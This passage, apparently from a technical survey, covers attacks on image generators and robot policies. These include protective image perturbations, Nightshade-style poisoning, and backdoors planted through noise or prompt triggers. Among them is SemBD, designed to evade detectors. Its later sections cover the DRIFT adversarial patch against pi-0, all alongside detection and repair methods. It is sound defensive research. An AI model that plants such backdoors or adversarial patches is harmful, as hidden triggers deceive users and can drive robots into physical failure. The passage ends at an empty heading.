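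An ablation removed the frequency penalty from the second stage but kept the same learned blur. Worst-case FID was slightly higher (114.0), while the structural similarity between the protected picture and the original fell from 0.93 to 0.69. This suggests that the blur makes the perturbation hard to remove and the penalty keeps it faint. None of the seven cleaning methods adapted the autoencoder. BlurGuard attacks the encoder, so an adaptation like CAT may well weaken it too.

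### Surviving a resize of unknown size

Phone photographs often have 10 megapixels or more, while editors work at roughly 0.25 to 4 megapixels. A 12-megapixel photograph may therefore shrink by a factor of about 1.7 to 7 in each direction, and its owner doesn't know the exact factor.

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation changes every pixel value by 4/255, up or down at random, averaging blocks of $4 \times 4$ pixels leaves changes of about 1/255. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize*, measured this weakening on 2-megapixel photographs. A perturbation computed at full size changed the edit by 0.157 LPIPS without shrinking, and by 0.044 when the photograph was shrunk threefold.

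Computing the perturbation on a smaller copy and enlarging it works only for some factors. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), chooses a random factor at each PGD step. This improves the average, but can leave the largest and smallest factors poorly protected. Guo and colleagues therefore aim at the worst factor. With $R_r$ for shrinking by a factor $r$, their method, SRIM, seeks

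$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_r\; \frac{\|\mathcal{E}(R_r(s+\delta)) - \mathcal{E}(R_r(s))\|}{\|\mathcal{E}(R_r(s))\|}$$

Because checking every factor at every step would be slow, SRIM places a few anchor factors across the range, each 1.4 times the previous one, and keeps a running average $d_k$ of the latent change at anchor $k$. It picks the next anchor with probability proportional to $\exp(-d_k/0.1)$, varies the factor slightly, and takes one PGD step on the copy at that factor. An anchor with an average latent change of 0.5 is therefore 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.6.

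Guo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model of the encoder, the best achievable worst-case protection falls only with the logarithm of $r_{\max}/r_{\min}$. Both ends of the range grow with the size of the photograph, so this ratio is always about 4 and larger photographs don't make the range harder to cover.

The tests used 160 photographs, typically of 11 megapixels, with a budget of 4/255 and two instructions, "Make it snowy winter" and "Turn this photo into a watercolor painting". The table shows how much the protection changed the edit, measured in LPIPS, at the least favourable factor. The three FLUX.2 editors share one autoencoder. PCA is an earlier encoder attack by some of the same researchers.

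| Protection | FLUX.2-klein 4B | FLUX.2-klein 9B | FLUX.2-dev | InstructPix2Pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard with EOT | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| Mist with EOT | 0.192 | 0.184 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| PCA with EOT | 0.163 | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.174 |
| SRIM's objective with EOT | 0.382 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.450 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

SRIM more than doubles the score of the best published baseline on the FLUX.2 editors. But most of this gain comes from its untargeted objective, since combining that objective with ordinary EOT already gives 0.382 on the smallest editor. The comparison omits EditShield, a natural baseline because it is also untargeted. It also omits BlurGuard, so it is unclear which of the two newer methods, SRIM or BlurGuard, holds up better.

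Choosing the weakest anchor more often doesn't seem to help either. In a test on 40 photographs, choosing anchors almost uniformly gave a worst case of 0.406, compared with 0.398 for the standard setting and 0.360 for EOT, so placing anchors at the ends of the range was enough.

SRIM's changes are also more visible than those of the other methods at the same budget. When both images are shrunk to one megapixel, the LPIPS between the protected and original photograph is 0.207 for SRIM, compared with 0.153 for Mist with EOT and 0.067 for PhotoGuard with EOT. When Guo and colleagues adjusted the budgets so that each method made a visible change of 0.10, SRIM still disrupted edits more, scoring 0.341 compared with 0.159 for the best published method. SRIM takes about three minutes to protect one photograph on a data-centre graphics processor.

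Other kinds of processing do far more damage than shrinking. These are worst-case results for the 40 photographs on FLUX.2-klein, with all the baselines using EOT:

| Processing after shrinking | SRIM | Mist | PCA | PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| One pass through the autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.120 | 0.133 |
| Slight blur | 0.284 | 0.113 | 0.095 | 0.109 |
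| JPEG compression | 0.150 | 0.101 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| Weak noise, then JPEG | 0.112 | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.083 |
| Stronger noise, then JPEG | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.053 | 0.063 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that SRIM remains the best in every row, but it loses more than 60% of its effect after compression and about 80% after stronger noise. The remaining 0.077 is no better than PhotoGuard's result without EOT at the least favourable factor, which they treat as a failure. Some of the 0.077 may come from the processing itself, which the table can't rule out because it doesn't include an unprotected photograph put through the same steps. Guo and colleagues also didn't test cleaning with a diffusion model, which is one of the stronger options.

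### What would show that a protection works?

LPIPS and FID show that protection changed an edit, but the changed edit can still be a convincing forgery. Guo and colleagues note that a protection disrupts an edit only when the latent change crosses some threshold, but they report averages and don't give a threshold. Tests with snow and watercolour effects give little evidence about whether a person stays recognisable in a compromising scene. A test should count the edits that follow the instruction and still show the right person, as judged by people who don't know which pictures are protected. The human judgements that Grebe and colleagues collected for VETO are closer to such a test than LPIPS or FID. For artists, the equivalent test is whether viewers mistake the imitation for the artist's own work.

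That count needs a comparison with unprotected pictures and with pictures carrying equally visible random noise. Without the unprotected pictures, a weak editor can make any protection look good. Tang and colleagues' experiment shows why the noise comparison matters.

In tests, the person editing the picture should also know how the protection works and be free to clean the picture, adapt the model and try several times. A picture should count as protected only if every attempt fails. Kim and colleagues come closest to this by using the worst result across seven cleaning methods, but they don't test adapting the model. Researchers could also keep a fixed set of protected pictures and retest it whenever a new editing model appears.

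Even if every attempt to edit 100 protected pictures fails, the true share that someone could edit with the same methods may still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The result also would not cover cleaning methods or models that appear later. A test can show at most how much more skill, time or money it takes to misuse a picture once it is protected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even this benefit disappears once someone finds an unprotected copy.

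## How are generators compromised through training data or weights, and can the damage be undone?

An attacker can also change the model itself, by supplying some of its training examples or by altering its weights before other people download them. Poisoning spoils what a model learns about a concept, so everyone who asks for that concept gets a worse picture. A backdoor changes the output only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual character in the prompt. Users will probably notice poisoning eventually, but a backdoor can stay hidden as long as nobody uses the trigger.

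### Poisoning a concept

Nightshade, the companion tool to Glaze, is the best-known poisoning attack on text-to-image models. It targets one concept at a time. To poison "dog", for example, an artist adds a faint perturbation to correctly captioned pictures of dogs so that a model's internal representation of each picture resembles that of a cat. A person checking the data still sees a correctly captioned dog, but a model trained on these pictures starts to associate the word "dog" with cats.

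A small number of poisoned pictures can change what a model learns about a concept because only the other pictures of that concept dilute them. Suppose a training set has a million pictures, of which 500 show huskies. Adding 100 poisoned husky pictures enlarges the set by only 0.01%, but they make up a sixth of its husky pictures.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, reproduced a simpler version of Nightshade with 100 pet photographs, using openly wrong captions instead of hidden perturbations. Training moved the embeddings of dog prompts the most, those of cat prompts less, and those of unrelated prompts hardly at all. Images generated from cat prompts also matched their prompts less well, so the damage spread to the concept that the attack had used as a replacement.

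This is limited evidence about Nightshade itself. A developer could filter out many wrong captions by discarding pictures with low CLIP scores, but Nightshade's perturbations should prevent this filtering. The embeddings also moved only because training changed the text encoder, which many training runs keep fixed.

Attackers who control only the data may find it harder to plant a backdoor. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, compared nine backdoor attacks and four defences under one protocol. One of the attacks, BiBadDiff, only adds mislabelled pictures to the training set. With 850 such pictures, the attacker's patch appeared in 34.1% of triggered images. BadT2I, whose attacker also controls the training procedure, reached 99.6% with 500 examples. BiBadDiff also produced worse images, with an FID of 105.2 compared with 21.3 for BadT2I. An FID this high suggests that the training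 run went badly, so the comparison may understate what poisoned data can do.

### Backdoors in the starting noise

BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, both from 2023, were among the first backdoor attacks on diffusion models. They target unconditional models, which generate images from noise without a prompt, so the trigger has to be in the noise. In tests by Lin and colleagues, BadDiffusion's trigger was a grey box added to the starting noise, and the attacker's chosen output was a cartoon cat.

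Let $r$ be the trigger, stored as an array that is zero outside the box, and let $x^*$ be the attacker's image. Ordinary diffusion training mixes data and noise as $a_t x + s_t e$. For a poisoned example, BadDiffusion adds a shift:

$$x_t = a_t x^* + s_t e + (1-a_t)\,r$$

At the noise end, where $a_t=0$ and $s_t=1$, this gives $e+r$, which is random noise with the grey box added. At the data end, it gives the cartoon cat. The attacker trains one network on both ordinary and poisoned examples, so it learns to denoise differently depending on whether the box is present.

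The network can distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones because small shifts to many values add up, as they do in attacks on the initial noise. If the trigger shifts 300 of the 3,072 values in a $32 \times 32$ colour image by 0.5, the centre of the noise distribution moves by $0.5 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 8.7$ standard deviations, which makes the two kinds of input almost impossible to confuse.

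The sampler removes only what the network predicts as noise, so the network must include part of $r$ in its prediction. For very small steps, a short calculation gives the required training targets:

$$e + \tfrac12 s_t r \ \text{(stochastic)}, \qquad e + s_t r \ \text{(deterministic)}$$

BadDiffusion trains the network for the original stochastic sampler, which needs only half as much correction as a deterministic sampler because it removes predicted noise twice as fast and replaces some of it with fresh noise. The network therefore supplies only half the correction that a deterministic sampler needs. This would explain why Lin and colleagues found that switching to DDIM, which is deterministic, raised the mean squared error between the output and the attacker's image from 0.02 to 0.36.

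TrojDiff blends the trigger with the noise instead of adding it. The sampler starts from

$$\gamma e + (1-\gamma)\,r$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, the value in the benchmark, this moves the centre of the noise by $0.4r$ and reduces its spread to 60%. The attacker can target a single image or a whole category, including one absent from the ordinary training data. TrojDiff also adapts the sampling procedure, so the attacker may need some control over the victim's sampling code as well as the weights. TrojDiff's error stayed at 0.07 when Lin and colleagues switched to DDIM.

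VillanDiffusion combines these ideas in a general formula,

$$x_t = a_t x^* + s_t e + c_t r$$

and works out the training target for different choices of $a_t$, $s_t$ and $c_t$ and different samplers. It also covers conditional models, where the trigger can be a phrase in the prompt. Lin and colleagues found that its error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with three fast deterministic samplers. However, their settings list a stochastic sampler as the one they trained for, so the mismatch may again be the cause.

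These are the benchmark's results for attacks that produce one fixed image. InviBackdoor optimises its trigger to be hard to see.

| Attack | Error against the attacker's image | FID without trigger | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 |
| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23.1 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, text trigger | 0.001 | 28.8 | 29.4 |

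The first four attacks targeted a model that generates $32 \times 32$ images and poisoned 10% of its training data. Raising that share to 30% lowered BadDiffusion's error to about 0.00003 and hardly affected FID. The text-trigger version attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 using only poisoned training data, so its result isn't directly comparable.

The attacks were much less effective on larger images. On $256 \times 256$ faces, with half the data poisoned, the error was 0.26 for BadDiffusion and 0.35 for VillanDiffusion. Lin and colleagues suggest that longer training might help. Noise triggers also require the attacker to choose the starting noise, so a service that generates its own noise is safe from them unless someone tampers with its random number generator, as DiffusionHijack does.

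### The same shift on a flow-matching path

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. On the straight path from the first section, the attacker can replace the noise $e$ with $e+r$ and the photograph with $x^*$:

$$x_t = (1-t)(e+r) + t x^*$$

Differentiating gives the velocity $x^*-e-r$. If a share $p$ of the training examples is poisoned, the attacker minimises

$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\|v_\theta(x_t^{\text{clean}},t)-(x-e)\|^2 + p\,\mathbb{E}\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(x^*-e-r)\|^2$$

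The best possible network averages the clean and poisoned velocities according to how likely each source is at the current point. For a starting point $z$ at $t=0$, the poisoned velocity gets the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\exp\!\big(\|r\|^2/2 - r\cdot z\big)}$$

In the example above, $\|r\|^2=75$. With $p=0.1$, the weight is practically 0 at $z=0$, exactly 0.1 at $z=r/2$ (halfway between the centres of the two noise distributions), and practically 1 at $z=r$. One velocity field can therefore contain both an ordinary path and a path to the attacker's image.

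With a deterministic sampler, the attacker doesn't need a correction factor, because training gives the right velocity directly. A stochastic sampler, however, calculates the noise from the velocity, so it would treat $e+r$ as ordinary noise and push the sample away from the poisoned path.

The BackdoorDM tests don't include a flow-matching model, so they give no evidence on whether this works in image generators. The flow-matching results below, on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, involve triggers in the prompt. The next section covers FlowHijack, an attack on robot-control models.

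### Recovering a noise trigger

Elijah and TERD defend against noise triggers by reconstructing $r$ from the model, searching for a shift in the noise that persists through the model's predictions. The formulas above show why a backdoor changes these predictions. At the noise end, an ordinary network predicts that its entire input is noise, so its average prediction for $e+r$ is about $r$, while a network with BadDiffusion's backdoor predicts $r/2$ on average.

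Elijah uses the recovered trigger to decide whether a model has a backdoor, then retrains the model to respond to that trigger as it would to ordinary noise. A successful repair should greatly increase the error against the attacker's image. Lin and colleagues report these changes:

| Attack | Change in error | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | +0.34 | +0.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | +0.13 | +1.5 |
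| TrojDiff | +0.04 | +11.7 |
| InviBackdoor | 0.00 | −39.3 |

Elijah works well against BadDiffusion, but it has little effect on TrojDiff and none on InviBackdoor. With InviBackdoor, retraining undid much of the damage to image quality while the trigger kept working, so better images after a repair don't mean the backdoor is gone.

TERD estimates the trigger, refines the estimate by running the sampler, and then compares incoming noise with the clean and triggered distributions. In the benchmark, it correctly classified all clean and triggered noise for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion, which is plausible given how far these triggers move the noise. The published detection results don't include InviBackdoor, which would have been the harder test.

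### Triggers in the prompt

Most users of text-to-image models type a prompt and never see the starting noise, so text triggers are more practical than noise triggers. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Just Enough* that users often copy prompts from untrusted sources, and that prompt-rewriting tools can insert unusual characters. A user can therefore activate a backdoor without knowing it.

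Rickrolling, an attack from 2023, changes only the text encoder. It starts with two copies of the encoder, keeps the original $\tau$ fixed and trains the copy $\hat\tau$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\cos\big(\hat\tau(c),\tau(c)\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\cos\big(\hat\tau(c_{\text{trigger}}),\tau(c_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts unchanged. The second trains the encoder to map a prompt containing the trigger, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin "o", to the embedding of the attacker's prompt. The attacker doesn't need the image generator, and anyone who uses the altered encoder in their own system also gets the backdoor.

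Other attacks change different parts of the system:

- BadT2I retrains the generator, using the original model to show what it should produce. Its trigger can be a zero-width space, which is invisible on the screen.
- Personalisation attacks use textual inversion or DreamBooth with the wrong pictures, so that "[V] dog" comes to mean a cat.
- EvilEdit changes the cross-attention matrices so that "beautiful dog" produces the keys and values for another animal. UCE uses this kind of edit to erase concepts.

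Lin and colleagues used all of them to replace dogs with cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They scored the images using GPT-4o's answers to yes-or-no questions about what the images showed. "Rest preserved" is the share of the prompt's other details that still appeared when the trigger was present, and "clean accuracy" is the share of details that appeared without the trigger.

| Attack | Success (%) | Rest preserved (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
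|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 | 5.5 | 83.4 | 287 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 13,859 |
| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 30.3 | 84.3 | 2,352 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 2,663 |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 17 |

EvilEdit plants a backdoor in 17 seconds and needs no training data. Lin and colleagues count it as a failure that Rickrolling poorly preserves the prompt's other details. But this version of the attack replaces the whole prompt with "A photo of a cat", so losing those details is intended.

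Measured success also depends on the judge, and EvilEdit's rate was 37.1% with an ordinary image classifier. It depends on the attacker's goal as well. BadT2I did much better at turning pictures black and white (91.3%) or adding a patch (99.6%) than at replacing dogs. Lin and colleagues suggest that changes that don't contradict the prompt are easier to plant.

Most attacks were weaker on Stable Diffusion 2. EvilEdit's success fell only from 61.1% to 52.6%, but DreamBooth's fell from 51.3% to 4.4%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's more diverse training data. The different text encoder or attack settings that suited the older model could also explain it.

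### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP text encoders, called CLIP-L and CLIP-G, and a much larger T5 encoder. Chen, Jeong and colleagues trained Rickrolling-style backdoors into each encoder separately and tried every combination. The number of encoders an attacker needs depends on the goal:

| Goal | Encoders needed | Success (%) | Success with small adapters (%) |
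|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | All three | 97.8 | 99 |
| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100 | 99 |
| Change the style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6 | 100 |
| Change an action | Both CLIP encoders | 76 | 77 |

Altering only the two CLIP encoders let the attack replace the whole prompt in 70% of trials, so the clean T5 encoder gave some protection, though none against replacing an object or changing a style. Training all three encoders raised the attack's success rate for actions to only 76%, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that the generator itself partly determines how objects interact.

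The last column shows their method, MELT, which leaves the encoders' weights fixed and trains small adapters like the LoRA in the third section. The adapters have between 6 and 11 million parameters, at most 0.2% of the total. Ordinary image quality hardly changed, with an FID of 24.3 to 25.0, compared with 24.5 for the clean model. The tests for whole prompts and styles used only 50 captions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

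An earlier attack, TWIST, turned dogs into cats in Flux by altering only one of its two text encoders, such as T5. So in both models, compromising one encoder can be enough to replace an object. These attacks don't need to change the velocity network, which processes the altered embedding as it would any other prompt, so flow matching offers no protection against them.

### Detecting triggers from attention

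T2IShield looks for text triggers in the cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each image location responds to each word. In an ordinary prompt, the maps for "dog" and "sofa" highlight different places. Some triggers override the whole prompt, which makes the maps for all its words similar. T2IShield flags prompts with unusually similar maps, tries to find the trigger word, and edits the model to treat that word as empty text.

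This works best when the trigger always produces the same image. Lin and colleagues saw the similar maps with VillanDiffusion's text trigger but not with EvilEdit, which replaces one object and leaves the other words' maps recognisable.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed a backdoor called SemBD to avoid such detection. Its trigger is a meaning instead of a word, for example a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user phrases it. Like EvilEdit, SemBD edits the cross-attention matrices. For each matrix $W$ with original value $W_0$, it minimises

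$$\sum \|Wc_{\text{trigger}} - W_0c_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum\|Wc_{\text{part}} - W_0c_{\text{part}}\|^2$$

The trigger embeddings $c_{\text{trigger}}$ come from 11 phrasings of the same scene. The second sum uses fragments of these phrasings to stop an incomplete description from activating the backdoor. The attacker's prompt also contains several objects, so that attention doesn't concentrate on one of them.

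The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each detector flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first row shows false alarms on a clean model. UFID changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the outputs stay suspiciously similar. NaviT2I looks for words that strongly affect the network's first step.

| Attack | Attack success | T2IShield, single prompt | UFID | NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
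| None | – | 11.4 | 18.7 | 9.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | 90.8 | 96.7 | 85.8 | 99.0 |
| Rickrolling | 97.6 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| BadT2I | 53.6 | 13.6 | 46.5 | 96.0 |
| EvilEdit | 100 | 35.2 | 37.0 | 22.2 |
| SemBD | 100 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 12.0 |

UFID and NaviT2I flag the SemBD backdoor hardly more often than they flag a clean model. T2IShield also does poorly against SemBD, but mainly because of the output the attacker chose. When the target contained only one object, T2IShield caught 100% of SemBD's triggered prompts, so a trigger based on meaning is not enough by itself to evade T2IShield.

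Such triggers also activate by accident. On SDXL, the backdoor appeared for 37.8% of prompts that left out the subject and 30.0% of those that left out the scene. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rates were 7.0% and 17.8%. Unrelated prompts never activated it, but users who write about similar scenes could activate it unintentionally.

### Comparing predictions from step to step

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, look for triggers in the noise predictions that the network makes during sampling. They found that these predictions change smoothly from one step to the next for ordinary prompts but often jump when a backdoor steers the image towards the attacker's goal. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures

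$$D_t = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat e_t, \hat e_{\text{next}})$$

where $\hat e_t$ and $\hat e_{\text{next}}$ are the predictions at neighbouring steps. It uses 500 clean prompts to calculate the usual mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at each step. It then flags a prompt if $D_t > \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$ at any of roughly the first 30 of 50 steps.

Checking many steps increases the risk of false alarms. If $D_t$ were normally distributed and independent across steps, a threshold of $k_t=2.5$ at every step would flag about 17% of clean prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore let $k_t$ range from 2.5 at steps where ordinary predictions vary most to 6 at steps where they are more stable.

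An auditor needs logs of the model's noise predictions but not its weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method averaged 86.1% accuracy over five backdoors, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I and 56.5% for the better version of T2IShield. Its accuracy ranged from 96.2% on VillanDiffusion to 74.4% on EvilEdit. The main tests didn't include SemBD.

Even a detector with 90% accuracy would be difficult to use on a busy service. If one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of clean prompts, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Such a detector is more useful for finding suspicious prompts for an auditor to inspect than for blocking them automatically.

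### Removing a text backdoor

Once an auditor has found one triggered prompt, Wang and colleagues repair the model with a method called TNC-Detox:

1. A language model expands the prompt into 100 variants without removing any of its words, so the trigger stays in place even if nobody knows what it is.
2. A clean reference model and the compromised model each generate an image for every variant.
3. Training teaches the compromised model to denoise the clean images correctly under the triggered prompts. A second loss term makes its predictions for the clean and compromised images less similar.
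4. Training uses only the part of the sampling path where the detector found jumps.

The table compares averages over four backdoors. REFACT and UCE are concept-editing methods, here aimed at the trigger.

| Repair | Attack success (%) | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9 | 42.9 |
| REFACT | 48.5 | 43.0 |
| UCE | 23.2 | 90.2 |
| TNC-Detox, first loss only | 39.2 | 42.0 |
| TNC-Detox | 1.5 | 42.4 |

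UCE works poorly against EvilEdit because the trigger "beautiful dog" also has an ordinary meaning. Erasing the phrase removes the backdoor but doesn't restore the model's ability to generate a dog from that prompt. TNC-Detox can restore it because the reference images show the correct output.

Restricting the training to certain steps mainly saves time. On one version of BadT2I, training on all steps reduced attack success to 0.3% after 200 updates, while TNC-Detox reached 0% after 50.

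The main limitation is that the repair needs a clean reference model. In these tests, the reference was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the attacker had compromised, so the owner could have gone back to that copy instead. The repair is useful when the owner has since taught the model something new. But FID here measures similarity to images from the reference model, so it doesn't show whether the model keeps those new abilities after the repair.

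Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, assume that the defender already knows the trigger phrase, though such a defender could also delete it from the prompt. They generate latents with and without the trigger, average the differences to find which regions it affects, and blend the clean latent into those regions. They report removing every pixel-patch backdoor they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Although the title calls this unlearning, the procedure they describe corrects the image's latent and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

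When Lin and colleagues used T2IShield to repair the object-replacement backdoors, every reported score fell to zero, including accuracy on clean prompts. This would mean the repaired models got nothing right, with or without a trigger. A failed run or a reporting error seems more likely, so we can learn little about T2IShield from this part of the benchmark.

Replacing words in the prompt with synonyms requires no access to the model. This lowered the success rate of the textual inversion attack from 88.7% to 40.0%, but had almost no effect on Rickrolling and raised BadT2I's success rate from 40.3% to 83.3%. Changing the prompt at random is therefore not a dependable defence.

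### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Removing the trigger may not fully restore the model. Chen and Zhu used the Rickrolling attack to link a trigger to black-and-white photographs in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Afterwards, even without the trigger, the model sometimes produced colour pictures when users asked for black and white.

To measure the change, they compared each prompt's embedding before and after the attack:

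$$1-\cos\big(\tau(c),\hat\tau(c)\big)$$

Chen and Zhu tested 120 prompts related to the attacker's goal and 120 unrelated ones. On average, the embeddings of related prompts changed 9.4 times as much as those of unrelated prompts for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.2 times as much for a blur backdoor and 1.5 times as much for a dog backdoor. They explain this as a local distortion in which training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding and nearby prompts move with them.

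CLIP scores confirmed a significant loss for black-and-white prompts, about a third in the worst cases. The 120 prompts combine 20 subjects with six near-synonyms for the style, so they aren't fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported $p<0.001$ suggests. The dog backdoor showed no significant loss. Chen and Zhu argue that the worst-affected dog prompts still scored lower, but the gap was small at the worst 5% and slightly reversed at the worst 1%.

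General quality tests miss this damage because few of their prompts ask for black-and-white pictures. The damage also depends on how the attacker plants the backdoor. Textual inversion, which leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, had little effect on other prompts.

Chen and Zhu argue that disabling the trigger leaves the distortion in place, but they report no experiment showing this. They recommend training the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. When a generator uses a public encoder without changes, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, it is easier to replace the suspicious encoder with the original, which removes both the backdoor and the distortion. That doesn't help if the attacker changed the generator's own weights, or if the owner needs a fine-tuned encoder.

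## How vulnerable are the flow-matching models that control robots?

Attacks on robots can do more harm than attacks on image generators, because a wrong output becomes a physical movement. Most research on such attacks concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for a robot arm. Common targets include two flow-matching models, pi-0 and its successor pi-0.5.

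### From camera images to movements

Pi-0 works from an observation $o$, which combines two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position. From this it generates an action chunk $A$, a list of upcoming commands for the arm and gripper. The procedure is the Euler sampling from the first section, with commands in place of pixels. The model starts from Gaussian noise $A_0 = e$ and repeats

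$$A_{t+h} = A_t + h\,v_\theta(A_t, t, o)$$

ten times with $h = 0.1$. In the usual test setup, the robot carries out the first five commands, takes new pictures and generates another chunk.

The observation stays the same during all ten sampling steps, and a change to a camera image affects each new chunk of actions for as long as the change remains in view.

Unlike flow-matching policies, token-based policies predict actions one token at a time, much as a language model predicts words. OpenVLA, for example, divides the range of each movement into bins and uses the bins as tokens. Pi-0-FAST also predicts tokens but uses the same vision-language model as pi-0, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of how they generate actions.

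### Random disturbances

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared pi-0, pi-0-FAST and OpenVLA on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tests applied 17 kinds of disturbance, including noisy images, bad lighting, reworded instructions and errors in the motor commands. Pi-0 completed 62.6% of tasks on average, compared with 34.4% for OpenVLA, and beat pi-0-FAST by 5.1 percentage points.

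The 5.1 points are better evidence for flow matching than the large gap to OpenVLA, because much of that gap may come from OpenVLA being a weaker policy in general. Even with irrelevant objects in the scene, the disturbance it handled best, OpenVLA completed only 72.3% of tasks, while pi-0 completed 93.1%.

The severity of the corruption also matters greatly. Pi-0 still completed 93.7% of tasks when Guo, Wu and colleagues blurred the images slightly. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests three levels of severity. Under motion blur, pi-0.5's success rate fell from 65.0% at the mildest level to 0.5% at the strongest. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it was still 70.0%.

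The motor commands were the most fragile part. Noise of 2.5% of the allowed range cut pi-0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. Guo, Wu and colleagues explain that a single mistake can take the robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered, where it makes further mistakes. An attacker who can shift the commands only slightly may therefore be able to stop the robot from finishing its task.

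None of this shows how pi-0 responds to an optimised attack, because the image disturbances were random or fixed in advance.

### One patch for every task

Optimised attacks on robot policies that generate actions by denoising date back to at least 2024, when DP-Attacker fooled diffusion policies with image changes designed to disrupt the denoising objective. *DRIFT* applies a similar idea to flow matching and argues that pi-0's robustness is largely illusory, because earlier attacks targeted the final action or the image encoder and ignored the sampling path between them.

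The attack places one square patch of $32 \times 32$ pixels in the image from the robot's wrist camera. The patch covers about 2% of the image and corresponds to a sticker 2 to 3 cm wide on the gripper. The attacker has full access to the policy's weights while designing the patch, but doesn't change them. The attacker can set the pixels inside the patch to any value and leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

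Let $o'$ be the observation with the patch and $A'_t$ the state that sampling reaches with it. For a chosen time $t$, the attacker can maximise

$$J_t = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(A'_t, t, o') - v_\theta(A_t, t, o)\big\|^2$$

DRIFT uses only $t=0$, where both states are the same noise $e$. As in the first section's toy case, a well-trained network's velocity at $t=0$ is its estimate of the average action chunk for the observation, minus $e$. The noise cancels when one velocity is subtracted from the other, so DRIFT searches for the patch that moves the estimated average action chunk as far as possible. Each PGD update needs one forward and one backward pass through the velocity network, instead of ten of each.

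The patch trains for 500 updates on 696 wrist-camera pictures from one of LIBERO's four task suites, called Spatial. The attacker then uses the same patch on all four suites, with 100 episodes per suite. The table shows attack success, meaning the share of otherwise successful tasks that the patch makes fail, averaged over the suites and three runs:

| Patch | pi-0 | pi-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 3.7% | 6.5% |
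| UADA, which targets the final action | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| EDPA, which targets the image encoder | 25.3% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patches for pi-0.5 and EDPA's patch for pi-0 measured $64 \times 64$ pixels, about 8% of the picture. DRIFT's patch also works on the three suites it wasn't trained on, so it isn't tied to particular objects or instructions.

The comparison with UADA only partly supports the claim about ignoring the sampling path. In this experiment, UADA's gradients ran back through all ten sampling steps, so it accounted for the path. Its results on pi-0.5 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points on Spatial, which is what one nearly perfect run and two failures would produce. Changing the final action seems to be a workable goal, but one that is hard to optimise for a small, universal patch.

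DRIFT shifted pi-0's commands by an average of 8.5% of the largest possible shift, against 4.3% for UADA and 3.6% for random colours. Roughly doubling the shift thus turned a weak attack into one that almost always succeeded, which fits the sharp drop that Guo, Wu and colleagues saw with noisy commands. Attack success also rose abruptly as the patch's colours were allowed to move further from their starting values, from at most 8.2% for limits up to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to 97% at 0.1.

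In five episodes that *DRIFT* examined, the attacked robot closed its gripper after about four control steps, long before it reached anything, compared with about 46 steps without the patch. The arm still travelled 40.6 cm on average, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm. On one task, the patch also received 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist-camera image, compared with 1.7% for the same area without the patch.

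### Which sampling steps are most vulnerable?

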